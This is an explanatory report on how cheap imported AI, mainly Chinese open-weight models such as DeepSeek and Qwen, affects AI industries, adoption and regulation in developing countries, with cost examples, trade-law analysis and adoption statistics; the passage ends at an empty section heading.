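# Low-Cost Imported AI and Domestic AI Capacity in Developing Economies

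## Open-weight models and the layers of a country's AI capacity

Low-cost imported AI is AI that people get from foreign developers for little or no money. It includes chatbots that anyone with a browser can use free, models that programmers rent cheaply, and models that firms download and run on their own machines. Most of the best downloadable models come from China. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, drew the world's attention to them in January 2025 when it released R1, a model that came close to the leading American systems and that anyone could copy. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, was already publishing its Qwen family of models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reported that by December 2025 Chinese developers had made 23 of the 25 highest-rated downloadable models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models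 by users' votes.

Few developing countries have companies that could produce comparable models. Analysts disagree about how the sudden supply of imported models affects these countries' AI firms and the countries' ability to test and regulate AI systems. Much of the disagreement is about what a country receives when it imports a model and which part of its own capacity the import affects.

### What a country receives

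A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine the text it produces in response to an input. Developers set these numbers in stages, starting with pretraining, an expensive stage in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as medical records or news in a local language, and produces a derivative model.

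The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify them. A closed model's weights stay on servers the developer chooses, and customers use the model through an app or a paid interface for other programs, called an API.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term overstates how much their developers release. Open-source software comes with its source code, so a competent programmer can see how it works and rebuild it. The equivalent for a language model would be its training data and training code, which Meinhardt and colleagues note that developers seldom share. The four Chinese model families they profile (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) came with weights, a description of the architecture and some code. A firm in Lagos that downloads one of them can therefore use and alter it, within the terms of the licence.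 But the firm cannot find out what data the model was trained on, and it could not repeat the pretraining even if it had the chips.

There are three ways to put such a model to work, and they ask very different things of the user.

Renting a model through an API requires the least local capacity. The user needs an internet connection, a means of payment and a programmer, and sends its data to whoever runs the servers. Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, sells DeepSeek's open-weight models through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Its customers are in much the same position as customers of a closed model. The main difference is that other companies may host the same weights, so customers can look for another provider.

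Hosting a model locally keeps the data local but requires hardware, and the amount depends on the model. R1 has 671 billion parameters. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, so it needs little computation for its size. But all 671 billion must still fit in memory, and at one byte each they take up about 671 gigabytes, more than any single AI chip holds. By contrast, the Qwen3 family starts at 0.6 billion parameters, and a model of about one billion can run on a smartphone without an internet connection. DeepSeek also released versions with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it had trained to imitate R1's reasoning.

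Fine-tuning requires chips for training as well as for running the model, though far fewer than pretraining does. Above all, it requires data that the original developer lacked. It is also the only one of the three that gives the user a model different from everyone else's.

### Six layers of domestic capacity

Domestic AI capacity means what a country's own people and institutions can do in AI. It can be divided into six layers: computing power, pretraining, fine-tuning, applications, evaluation and regulation. Because a country can be strong in one layer and have almost nothing in another, judging an import layer by layer is more useful than judging it by its effect on capacity as a whole.

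Computing power requires AI chips, buildings to house and cool them, steady electricity and fast network links. A downloaded model provides none of these and, if anything, increases demand for them, since someone has to run it.

Few governments outside the richest countries have bought enough computing power for pretraining, which also requires a huge quantity of text and an experienced team. The team may be the hardest to find. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the strength of Chinese developers largely to years of state investment in engineering education and public AI research, which produced a large pool of skilled people, increasingly trained in China. An open-weight model gives a country the product of this layer, a pretrained model, but not the ability to pretrain another.

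Fine-tuning requires a modest number of chips, a few good engineers and a well-chosen dataset. For many languages nobody has assembled the dataset, and a foreign developer with no customers who speak the language has little reason to. Local firms and universities have an advantage here that does not depend on money alone.

Applications are the products that people use, such as a crop-advice service, a tutoring app, or software that sorts insurance claims. They need programmers, knowledge of the local market, and customers who are online. In the global South, 65.7% of people use the internet and 48.2% have basic digital skills, compared with 90.1% and 70.1% in the North, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak management and weak institutions as obstacles. It advises developing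 countries to adapt affordable, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs, and to leave building frontier models to others. This would mean concentrating on the fine-tuning and application layers. Whether a country loses something by giving up pretraining is disputed.

Evaluation capacity consists of the people, computing power, test sets and legal access needed to measure what a model does and how it fails. Test sets are a bottleneck for the same reason that training data are. MMMLU, a widely used multilingual test of knowledge, covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. A health ministry whose patients speak some other language has to find another test or write one. Developers' own scores are a poor substitute. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that many leading models performed differently in its tests than in their developers' published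 results.

Regulation needs a law, officials who understand the technology well enough to apply that law, and leverage over foreign suppliers, meaning a penalty the government can impose or a benefit it can withhold. A government has much more leverage over a supplier with a local office and local revenue than over the use of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The layers depend on one another to different degrees. A country can build applications on a rented model with very few chips of its own, but if it has no means of evaluating AI systems, it can hardly regulate them without relying on others' tests.

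### How far the imports have spread

The most widely quoted figures on AI use by country come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts the share at the end of 2025 at 24.7% in the global North and 14.1% in the global South. The company has since updated the series twice. The September 2026 edition put the North at 28.8% and the South at 16.2% for the second quarter, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

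| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap has widened in percentage points. But use grew by about 25% in both groups over the whole period, and slightly faster in the South in the latest quarter. Use also varies widely within the South. At the end of 2025, the estimates were 23.5% for Vietnam, 15.7% for India and 5.1% for Cambodia.

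Microsoft also estimates that DeepSeek's share of chatbot use was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. The rate of DeepSeek use in Africa was two to four times that in other regions. Microsoft says this is because the chatbot is free and requires no credit card, and because Chinese companies, including Huawei, promoted it through telecom partnerships.

The method behind these numbers is weakest for poor countries, where this report needs it most. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Microsoft starts with telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company, and finds the share of users who visit AI sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or its own Copilot. It multiplies that share by a factor for how common PCs and tablets are in the country, then scales the result up for phones, assuming that people divide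 their AI use between phone and computer as they divide their web use in general. The researchers set a minimum of 0.1 for the device factor so that estimates for the poorest countries would not be unrealistically low.

If 40% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites, the country is assigned the floor value, and its phones carry three times as much web traffic as its computers, the estimate is 4% of the working-age population for computers and 12% for phones. Subtracting a little for people who use both gives about 15.5%. Three quarters of that figure depends on an assumption about phones that the researchers call difficult to validate, and the rest depends on a floor that they chose.

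The method also pools countries with little data. Ethiopia, Uganda and six other East African countries all have the same figure, 6.8%, in the table for late 2025. Niger shares its 9.3% with Nigeria and ten other West African countries. If Microsoft pooled its DeepSeek estimates in the same way, its finding about Africa rests on far fewer separate observations than the number of countries suggests. Telemetry is also thin in Russia and parts of China, two of the places where DeepSeek's share looks largest. Microsoft sells a competing chatbot, so it has a stake in how people see Chinese AI. This is not evidence that it distorted the results, but outsiders cannot check the raw data.

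Estimates of AI use in Kenya vary widely by method. One survey found that 97.5% of Kenyan adults who are online had used an AI tool in the past month, while another major report put use in Kenya at 8.7% (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*). Microsoft's figure for late 2025 was 8.1%. Part of the difference arises because a survey of people already online leaves out everyone who is not.

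A more basic difficulty is that Microsoft's telemetry records visits to chatbot sites, so it does not capture a hospital that runs a downloaded Qwen model on its own computers. Someone who opens DeepSeek's free chatbot is using a service on DeepSeek's servers, much as a ChatGPT user relies on OpenAI's, and the open weights make no difference to that person.

The available evidence on that kind of use comes mostly from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama, from the American company Meta, as the site's most downloaded model family. In the year to August 2025 Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads and American developers for 15.8%. The Chinese lead was much wider among derivative models. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of the new derivatives on the site in September 2025 were based on a Chinese model.

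Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated systems repeatedly download the same model, which inflates the count, while a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it. Counts of derivative models are also hard to interpret, because a copy that someone has only compressed to fit a smaller machine can count alongside one that a team spent months retraining. Sources also disagree on the totals. Hugging Face counts about 151,000 models derived from Qwen, while Alibaba counts more than 300,000. Alibaba has a commercial interest in the larger number, since it hopes people who adopt its free models will buy its cloud services.

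Most importantly, neither count is broken down by the user's country. The 63% refers to where the base model came from, so a Swahili model that a Kenyan team built on Qwen adds to the Chinese share. To judge the effect on developing countries, one would need to know who is building on these models.

Closed models can be cheap imports too. American companies offer free versions of their chatbots and cover the cost with money from investors or paying customers. Microsoft attributes part of South Korea's jump in AI use during 2025 to OpenAI giving all ChatGPT users a model with much better Korean. A local company selling its own chatbot faces as much competition from free ChatGPT as from free DeepSeek, but ChatGPT gives it no weights to build on.

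There are three competing views of how free and nearly free foreign models affect developing countries. The first is that they crowd out local developers by taking the customers and investment those developers need. The second is that they make more local developers viable by giving them a foundation they could never have afforded to pretrain. The third is that firms and governments that build on foreign models come to depend on suppliers that would be expensive and slow to replace if they withdrew.

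## The case that cheap imports crowd out local developers

The most outspoken defenders of the crowding-out view are in India. Rishi Bal runs BharatGen, a government-backed consortium that builds language models for Indian languages. In February 2026 he said that foreign companies were dumping AI on the country (Arun Padmanabhan, *'Price dumping of AI into India'*, 2026). Bal said that if a firm spent a trillion dollars making any other product and then gave it away in India, the country would ban the import. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the model developer Sarvam, warned that India could become a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026). He said India now exports data and imports intelligence, much as it exported cotton and imported cloth in colonial times.

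Rodrigo Nogueira, founder of the Brazilian developer Maritaca AI, makes the same case at greater length, and several African researchers make a similar one about translation software. Nearly all of these people have money at stake. BharatGen depends on public funds, and Nogueira proposes a public programme that would pay companies like his. They would also be the first to notice if they were losing customers. Bal concedes that cheap foreign AI raises productivity in the short term, which he says makes for "a hard conversation".

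### How a free product could cost a country a skill

The basic argument is that local developers have to recover their costs from people who can get a foreign product for free. The Indian non-profit CyberPeace, in *The Hidden Cost of Free AI*, describes free offers as a way to sign up millions of users before Indian start-ups can catch up. Kapoor and Saad, two Indian analysts, think the contest was largely over by 2025, when ChatGPT held about 74% of the chatbot market. They see little benefit for Indian start-ups in cheaper subscriptions.

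Investors can withdraw even before customers do. In 2022 Meta released No Language Left Behind, a free model that translates 200 languages, 55 of them African. *Frugal AI* (Gebru, 2026) reports that potential investors then told small firms such as Lesan, which builds translation tools for Ethiopian languages, to close because Meta had solved the problem. Potential customers told them to come back when they covered more languages. *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru, 2023) says that Meta's claims were inaccurate and drew resources away from local start-ups. If so, a free release can harm local firms even if it works poorly, because investors pay for future revenue and an announcement is enough to change their forecast. However, this evidence is testimony from a small circle of colleagues. Gebru reports what founders told her, without naming an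 investor or a sum, and Hadgu co-founded Lesan.

Local firms also lose data. Bal and Raghavan both say that the questions Indians type into ChatGPT help improve a foreign model, which Indians then pay to use. Asmelash Teka Hadgu makes a related complaint in *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI*, saying that Meta failed to credit HornMT, his team's free set of translations for languages of the Horn of Africa. The complaint about users' questions applies only to models that run on the supplier's servers, so a local firm can lose customers to a model with free weights without the supplier collecting those customers' data.

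In this argument, the most serious harm from cheap imports is that local developers lose practice. Economists call skill that a firm gains only by producing "learning by doing", and training language models seems to involve a lot of it. Nogueira's *Scaling LLM training at Maritaca AI* describes how customer complaints help decide what the next model must do better, and how hundreds of small experiments precede each large training run. A lab that loses its customers to imports loses this feedback, along with revenue that could fund the experiments.

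A made-up example shows how a temporary price cut could do permanent harm. Suppose that a lab's cost per model falls by 20% each time it doubles the number of models it has made, a common rate in studies of manufacturing. The first model costs 100, the second 80 and the fourth 64. A Brazilian lab has made four, and foreign rivals charge 70, so it can compete. If it makes four more each year, its cost will fall to about 45 by the twelfth model, two years later. Now suppose that a foreign developer gives its models away for those two years. The Brazilian lab sells nothing, so it stops making models. The foreign developer keeps learning and charges 55 when the giveaway ends. The Brazilian lab could have been making models for 45 by then, but its cost is still 64, or more if its engineers have left, so Brazilians go on paying 55.

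The example assumes that nobody will lend the lab enough to survive the giveaway and that experience keeps its value. A lender who foresaw the cost of 45 would have good reason to lend, but lenders may not foresee it, or may fear that trained staff will take what they know to a competitor. Economists apply a stricter test to decide when such a failure justifies protecting an infant industry. The second assumption may not hold either, since Nogueira himself observes that techniques in the field change every 12 to 24 months. If so, part of what the lab missed would have been obsolete anyway, and a latecomer has less to catch up on. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, released R1 within two years, though it could hire from China's large pool of trained engineers.

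According to the argument, talent leaves next, because an engineer who wants to pretrain models and finds no local lab doing it must emigrate or do something else. The evidence for this step is mostly analogy. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, the American start-up founder bturtel writes that when US companies moved production abroad, the country's capacity to make machine tools roughly halved and the supplier networks left with the factories. He expects free models to push more engineers into fine-tuning and leave fewer building models from scratch.

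The last step in the argument is that the country cannot return to AI development at a reasonable cost. Nogueira, in *Why Brazil needs to train its own AIs from scratch*, estimates that pretraining a frontier model costs from $100 million to more than $1 billion, compared with $1–10 million for continuing the pretraining of an open-weight model. He warns against treating DeepSeek's figure of about $5 million as the price of entry, because it excludes the hundreds or thousands of smaller runs through which a team learns to carry out the large one.

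His own remedy, however, is much cheaper. It would fund 20 Brazilian teams, then the best eight, then the best three, for R$266 million over 18 months, or about $53 million at the exchange rate he uses. He wants to build a workforce that knows how to pretrain models, and does not expect the plan to produce a rival to GPT-5.5. He encourages the teams to start from OLMo 3, whose American developer published its data and code along with the weights. If the plan works, Brazil could regain the missing practice for roughly a quarter of the R$1 billion that its national AI plan first proposed for a Brazilian model. Irreversible loss is more plausible for a country with a far smaller budget and no company like Maritaca to start from.

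### What counts as dumping

Bal borrowed the word "dumping" from trade law, where it has a narrower meaning. Under World Trade Organization rules, a company dumps a product when it exports it for less than it charges at home. If home sales don't allow a fair comparison, investigators can use the price in a third country, or the cost of production plus a reasonable profit. The importing government may then add a duty no larger than the difference, provided it shows that the dumped imports harm a domestic industry. The rules do not provide for the ban Bal had in mind.

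Open-weight models don't fit the definition of dumping well. DeepSeek's weights are free in both China and India, so the export price is no lower than the home price. A chatbot subscription that costs money in California and is free in India comes closer, but anti-dumping rules cover goods, and a subscription is a service.

The cost test is also hard to apply, because training a model is expensive but each further copy costs almost nothing. If a developer spends $200 million on a model that a million people use, the average cost is $200 per user. With 100 million users, it is $2. An investigator would have to choose a number of users before calculating how far the price was below cost. Films and software have the same cost structure, and giving such products away does not prove an intent to harm anyone.

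Competition law has a concept of predatory pricing, and courts often test for it by comparing the price with the cost of serving one more customer. Some also ask whether the company could later raise prices enough to recover its losses. A free chatbot looks worse than a free download under the first test, because every answer costs money for chip time and electricity. The second test is hard to meet with open weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that thousands of people already have. The last free version then limits what anyone can charge for a model of similar quality until that version becomes obsolete.

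Indian entrepreneurs made a similar complaint in late 2016, when the founders of Flipkart, an online shop, and Ola, a taxi app, accused their bigger foreign competitors of "capital dumping". Ananth Padmanabhan (2017) replied that Flipkart and Ola were not very Indian themselves, and that the accusation was really about large firms and small ones. His point applies partly to AI. A free chatbot from a rich Indian conglomerate would take as many customers from Sarvam as a free American one, but it would keep the engineers and their experience in India, which is what the learning argument is about.

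### Why developers give models away

If foreign models stay free permanently, a country that never learns to pretrain its own has mainly given up an industry, much like a country that imports all its aircraft. The hypothetical lab suffers its full loss only if prices stay low long enough to close it and then rise. Suppliers' motives affect which outcome is more likely.

Some companies that give AI models away make their money from other products. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, quotes Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, as saying that open models create demand for computing. Alibaba's cloud revenue in the quarter to September 2025 was 34% higher than a year earlier. A company like this can keep giving models away as long as enough of the people who build on them rent its servers.

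DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, have no such cloud business. Developers like these may release models free to become known. Ngai and Leung (2026), in *China isn’t trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, put the Chinese software market at about a quarter of the American one, with customers who are reluctant to pay, so Chinese start-ups look abroad from the beginning. One founder told them that companies use open models as a "global hook" and release better closed ones later. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in 2024 that open-sourcing a leading model would probably be irrational and that laggards were the ones who might do it. His company released open weights the following year. If this is the motive, free releases will end when the developer no longer feels behind, which may be soon. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*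 (2026) reports that by mid-October Chinese models had led American ones for 24 weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models.

Chinese provinces also subsidise AI developers, with vouchers that cover 20–50% of the cloud costs of training. By early 2026, Chinese developers had registered 820 language models with the regulator. Kotasthane and his co-authors argue that so many subsidised competitors drive prices towards zero, and that mergers and failures would relieve the pressure. They also think that free models bring China prestige and hurt American laboratories by making it harder to charge for access. The low prices could close a translation start-up in Accra even if nobody intended to harm it.

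Kotasthane and colleagues expect China to begin restricting its best models around late 2028, perhaps by publishing the weights six months after the paid version. But they also see a reason for doubt, since China never restricted exports of solar panels because its manufacturers' profits depended on selling them everywhere. Nogueira is more pessimistic. He says the only question is when companies will stop releasing frontier open-weight models, and he notes that Alibaba released the open version of Qwen3.6 only at 35 billion parameters, a size he compares with OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model.

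### The industry that might have formed

Many people object to this argument on the grounds that most developing countries have no model industry to lose. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counted 257 models on sale worldwide, of which two came from India, a country with far more engineers than most. According to the headline, the cheapest model is also the weakest. That is a problem for the claim that foreign prices are to blame, because if customers pass over the cheapest model, raising its rivals' prices may not help it much.

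Factors other than cheap imports could explain why there are few local developers. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* cites a survey of African data scientists in which 1% had AI chips on their own premises and 4% paid for chips in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools. Paying customers are also scarce. According to Inc42's *Jio Moment In AI Race?*, Indians spent only $8 million on ChatGPT subscriptions from 2023 until foreign companies began their big discounts. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame Indian policy in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* About 83% of the government's computing subsidies went to builders of foundation models, and 0.8% went to researchers and students. Not all founders feel threatened by imports, either. In Analytics India Magazine's *The Heavy Price of Free AI in India*,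 Ankush Sabharwal of CoRover.ai said he expected some short-term effects at most.

Defenders of the crowding-out view can reply that cheap imports prevent a local industry from forming. Trade law recognizes this kind of harm, allowing duties when dumping materially delays the establishment of a domestic industry as well as when it injures an existing one. Critics of used-clothing imports make a similar argument about African garment factories that never opened. The claim is hard to test because firms that were never founded leave no financial records, and a country could lack local developers either because cheap imports kept them out or because it never had the chips or the customers.

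The local developers that did enter the market are also ambiguous evidence. In 2026 BharatGen released a model with 17 billion parameters, and Sarvam released one with 105 billion. In South Africa, the start-up Vambo AI trained a model from scratch for 12 African languages, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). Entry therefore continued after cheap models arrived. But BharatGen and Sarvam had government help, and Vambo's model has only 1.5 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's R1 is more than 400 times larger. Sarvam has also begun selling access to foreign models, including Chinese ones, alongside its own. It may be retreating from developing its own models, or it may be using the revenue to fund the next one.

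Comparing places that cheap models reached at different times would provide better evidence. Meta's translation model, for example, covered 55 African languages and left out many others. If crowding out is real, start-ups working on the 55 should have raised less money after 2022 than earlier trends suggested, while funding for those working on the omitted languages followed its earlier trend. If there was no industry to crowd out, funding should have been low in both groups before the release and no lower afterwards. Meta did not choose its languages at random, so a researcher would have to match the two groups by number of speakers and amount of online text.

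Records of why firms failed would also help. They would support Bal if start-ups had working chips and paying customers until a free rival appeared, and his critics if the start-ups never had either. Records of where the engineers went next would show whether the country lost their experience to foreign laboratories or kept it in, for example, a local bank.

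## The case that cheap imports give local developers something to build on

Cheap foreign models take customers from Indian developers like Sarvam, but they also cut costs for Indian companies that build products on them. Economists distinguish the competition channel, which affects local firms that sell the same thing as the import, from the input channel, which affects local firms that use the import to make something else. Cheap imported steel, for example, hurts a country's steelworks and helps its bicycle factories. People who welcome cheap models expect the input channel to matter more, because most developing countries have hardly any model developers and could have thousands of app makers.

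### Starting from someone else's model

In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Jane Munga tells US policymakers that African developers choose models for "affordability, access, and agency". Loyalty to China has little to do with their choice. By agency she means control over the product, which a team gets from weights it can retrain without paying a fee per use. "Developers are choosing what China offers," she writes, and they would choose differently if American companies offered something better. The developer of Sunflower, a Ugandan language model based on Qwen, has already used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Munga overstates what developers receive when she says that users of open-weight models also get the full training data, which the large Chinese developers do not publish.

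Shikoh Gitau runs the Kenyan digital consultancy Qhala. In *中国AI技术帮助非洲书写未来*, a Chinese translation of a *Foreign Policy* article, 彼得斯 (2026) reports her view that African developers pick whichever tool suits local needs, and that for now Chinese models are faster and cheaper to train. She thinks Africa's best opening is in small models for a single field such as farming, medicine or teaching. Few African languages have enough written text to pretrain a large model. But an existing model has already learned from other languages how to summarise a document or follow an instruction, so a small dataset can be used mainly to teach it the new language or subject.

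Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the IT services company Infosys, is the best-known Indian advocate of this approach. IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026) quotes him as saying in August that AI infrastructure, in which he includes large models, "eventually gets commoditised" and that the value moves to applications. He thinks India has an advantage in applications because of its many languages, small businesses and public digital systems, such as the Aadhaar identity scheme. Earlier, at a Meta summit in Bengaluru, he had said that India should let "the big boys" in Silicon Valley spend billions on large models. According to TelecomTalk, he wanted Indians to use those models to create synthetic data and then train small models on it. For example, a team might ask a large model to write 50,000 questions and answers about crop disease, have agronomists correct a sample,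 and use the result to train a model small enough to run on a phone. DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows this use, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to train competing models.

Nilekani's Indian critics argue in Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models* that he overestimates the cost of building a useful model and underestimates Indian ingenuity. The Indian government's position is between the two. A February 2026 paper from its Press Information Bureau says open-source models lower costs and barriers to entry, but still calls for Indian models to reduce dependence on foreign ones.

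These advocates have interests too. Infosys makes money by building systems for other companies, and Qhala advises people who adopt technology. Much of the reporting on satisfied African users comes from Chinese state media. No one has a good count of the firms that benefit. The Linux Foundation says that 76% of Indian startups have built their products with open-source AI. Taken literally, that would be over 150,000 of India's more than 200,000 startups. The figure probably describes a narrower group, and "open-source AI" can include free programming tools as well as models.

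### What a tariff on models would cost an app maker

The input argument implies that the import restrictions Rishi Bal of BharatGen has in mind would tax the app makers. Economists measure this effect with the effective rate of protection, the percentage by which a country's tariffs raise or lower a firm's value added. Value added is the price of the firm's product minus the cost of the inputs it buys, which is what the firm has left for wages, rent and profit.

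Suppose that an app sells for 1 under free trade and that the model inside it costs a fraction *a* of that price. The app maker's value added is then 1 − *a*. A tariff at rate *t*ₒ on imported apps lets the local firm charge 1 + *t*ₒ before its customers switch to the import. A tariff at rate *t*ᵢ on models raises its input cost to *a*(1 + *t*ᵢ). Its value added becomes 1 + *t*ₒ − *a*(1 + *t*ᵢ), which differs from the free-trade level by *t*ₒ − *a* × *t*ᵢ. Dividing that difference by the original value added gives

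effective rate of protection = (*t*ₒ − *a* × *t*ᵢ) / (1 − *a*)

Suppose an app sells for $100 and its maker spends $40 of that on the model. The government puts a 25% tariff on models and none on apps. The model now costs $50, but the app maker can't raise its price, because customers can still buy a foreign app for $100. Its value added falls from $60 to $50. The formula gives the same answer: (0 − 0.4 × 0.25) / 0.6, or about −17%. The tariff on models therefore acts as a 17% tax on the local app maker's value added. To cancel it, the government would need a 10% tariff on apps, which customers would pay through higher prices.

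The same tariff is very good for a local model developer. If chips and electricity make up half the price of its model and carry no tariff, the 25% tariff gives the developer effective protection of 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%. Bal and Nilekani can therefore both be right about the interests of the people they speak for.

Downloaded files aren't charged customs duty, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that raises the cost of using foreign models, such as a tax on API payments or a rule that firms must buy from a domestic supplier that charges 25% more. A government could also target only free chatbots, which are Bal's main complaint, and leave APIs and open weights alone. That would not raise app makers' costs. Neither would a subsidy to BharatGen, though taxpayers would have to fund it.

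The formula describes a single point in time. It leaves out learning by doing, which the case for protection rests on, so a defender of Bal could accept the 17% in exchange for having an Indian supplier later. It also holds the share *a* fixed, even though an app maker facing a more expensive model would look for a smaller one or use the expensive one less.

The input argument also makes a more questionable assumption, that the price of the finished app stays the same. If a foreign developer halves the price of its model, the local app maker's model cost falls from $40 to $20, and its value added rises from $60 to $80. But its foreign competitors can buy the same model at the same price. If they cut the price of their apps from $100 to $90 and the local firm has to match them, its value added is $70, and it keeps only half of the gain. If competition from free chatbots lowers the price to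 $70, its value added is $50, and the firm is worse off than before. In this example, the firm gains only if the app's price falls by less than $20.

Whether a firm gains or loses from cheap imported AI depends on how closely its product resembles a free chatbot. A start-up that sells English essay practice is in trouble. One that answers farmers' phone calls in a language ChatGPT handles badly, or that works with the paperwork of Nigerian insurers, can keep most of what it saves on AI. The argument that cheap AI is a useful input for local firms is therefore strongest for those that have something a foreign competitor can't get, usually data or customers. Economists have studied how much manufacturers in Ethiopia and elsewhere gain from cheaper inputs.

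### Four ways to get a model, and what they cost

People who call foreign models an affordable foundation are comparing them with the cost of pretraining a model. Quansah (2025), in *DeepSeek R1*, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI told an Indian audience it was hopeless to build an AI system on a $10 million budget. Quansah thinks DeepSeek disproved this with its reported cost of $5.6 million, though he notes that many specialists doubted the number. Nogueira also warns against treating it as the price of entry. Quansah does not separate two claims. The first, that African countries could now train such models themselves, depends on the disputed figure. The second, that African developers can download R1 and adapt it to Swahili, Hausa or Amharic, would be true however much R1 cost to train.

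Fine-tuning an existing model can be much cheaper than using a commercial service. Sentai Simons built JibuDocs, a Kenyan tool that turns paper legal records into searchable databases, by fine-tuning a Chinese model on about a million legal files. Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026) reports that he spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance, and that he estimated a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost over $1 million. He said he would not have a business without the saving.

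The $25,000 figure is plausible, but the $1 million figure is harder to reproduce. It comes to about $1 a file. At the June 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.7, $25 per million output tokens (words or fragments of words), $1 buys 40,000 tokens. That is around 30,000 English words, far more than a database entry needs. Simons may have counted the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, or several years of use. Cheaper closed models exist, so the fair comparison would have been with one of those.

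Fine-tuning costs more in some languages. According to 华侨网's *“训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), Gitau puts the cost of training with African languages at 3 to 30 times that of English, because so little of the text is digital or in a usable format. Much of that money goes to people who collect, transcribe and check text, an expense that a free base model does not reduce.

| Route | Cost | Source of the figure |
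|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a frontier model | $100 million to over $1 billion | Nogueira's estimate |
| Continuing the pretraining of an open-weight model | $1–10 million | Nogueira's estimate |
| Fine-tuning a model for one product, with upkeep | About $25,000 | JibuDocs' founder, in Xinhua |
| Renting through an API, per million output tokens | $3.40 (Kimi), $25 (Claude Opus 4.7), $30 (GPT-5.5) | Prices in June 2026, from 彼得斯 |
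| Self-hosting a small model on one rented server | $1,460 a month | Illustrative: $2 an hour for 730 hours |

By these figures, the cheapest frontier pretraining costs 4,000 times as much as JibuDocs did. The comparison is loose, since frontier pretraining produces a general-purpose model and JibuDocs is a single product, but it explains why someone with $25,000 and a good idea sees foreign weights as an opportunity.

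### When running your own server pays

A firm that has chosen an open-weight model can use it through a hosting company's API or run it on its own server. A server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while an API charges only for use, so the cheaper option depends on volume. Suppose the server costs $1,460 a month and a provider sells the same small model for $0.50 per million tokens. The API is then cheaper below 1,460 / 0.50 = 2,920 million tokens a month.

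If one question and its answer use 1,000 tokens, a firm would need 10,000 customers asking about ten questions each, every day, to reach the threshold of 2.9 billion tokens a month. Few start-ups in Kampala or Dhaka have that much traffic. The server would have to process about 1,100 tokens per second if the work were spread evenly over the month, and about 4,600 if it arrived only in office hours. A single chip may not manage the higher rate, in which case the firm never breaks even. Paying an engineer $1,000 a month for maintenance raises the threshold to 4.9 billion tokens.

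The price of the alternative matters just as much. The same server would pay for itself above about 430 million tokens compared with Kimi at $3.40, and above 58 million compared with Claude Opus 4.7. But a $1,460 server can't run a model as capable as either, so the comparison only applies to tasks that a small model does well enough. Nigeria's Curacel, which processes insurance claims, found such tasks in data extraction and classification. It uses models from the Chinese developer Zhipu for high-volume work and keeps Western models alongside them.

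Self-hosting therefore saves money mainly for banks, telecom companies, insurers and others with a large, steady flow of routine text. Others may self-host even when it costs more. Hospitals, courts and ministries may have to keep records inside the country, and some users have no reliable connection to a server abroad. China Daily (2026) cites Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at a Kenyan university, who considers control the main advantage of open weights and points to local hosting as an example. A clinic that sends 100 million tokens a month would pay $50 for the API or $1,460 for the server, so keeping its data in the country would cost an extra $1,410 a month.

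Local hosting companies can bring that price down by putting many customers on one machine. EverseTech, a Kenyan start-up that builds local computing infrastructure, is trying to do this. Its founder, Michael Michie, says in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) that most of his clients choose Chinese models, partly because Kenya has few AI chips and these models need less computing power. Ten clinics that share a server pay $146 each. Wayan Vota, who co-founded the development-technology blog ICTworks, wants donors to pay for shared regional computing power, open language datasets and small models that run on devices Africans already own.

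Small firms that will never host a model still benefit because other companies can. Any company with enough chips may sell access to Qwen, so competition keeps the price close to cost, and a start-up can rent access at that price without buying a server.

### The evidence from open-source software

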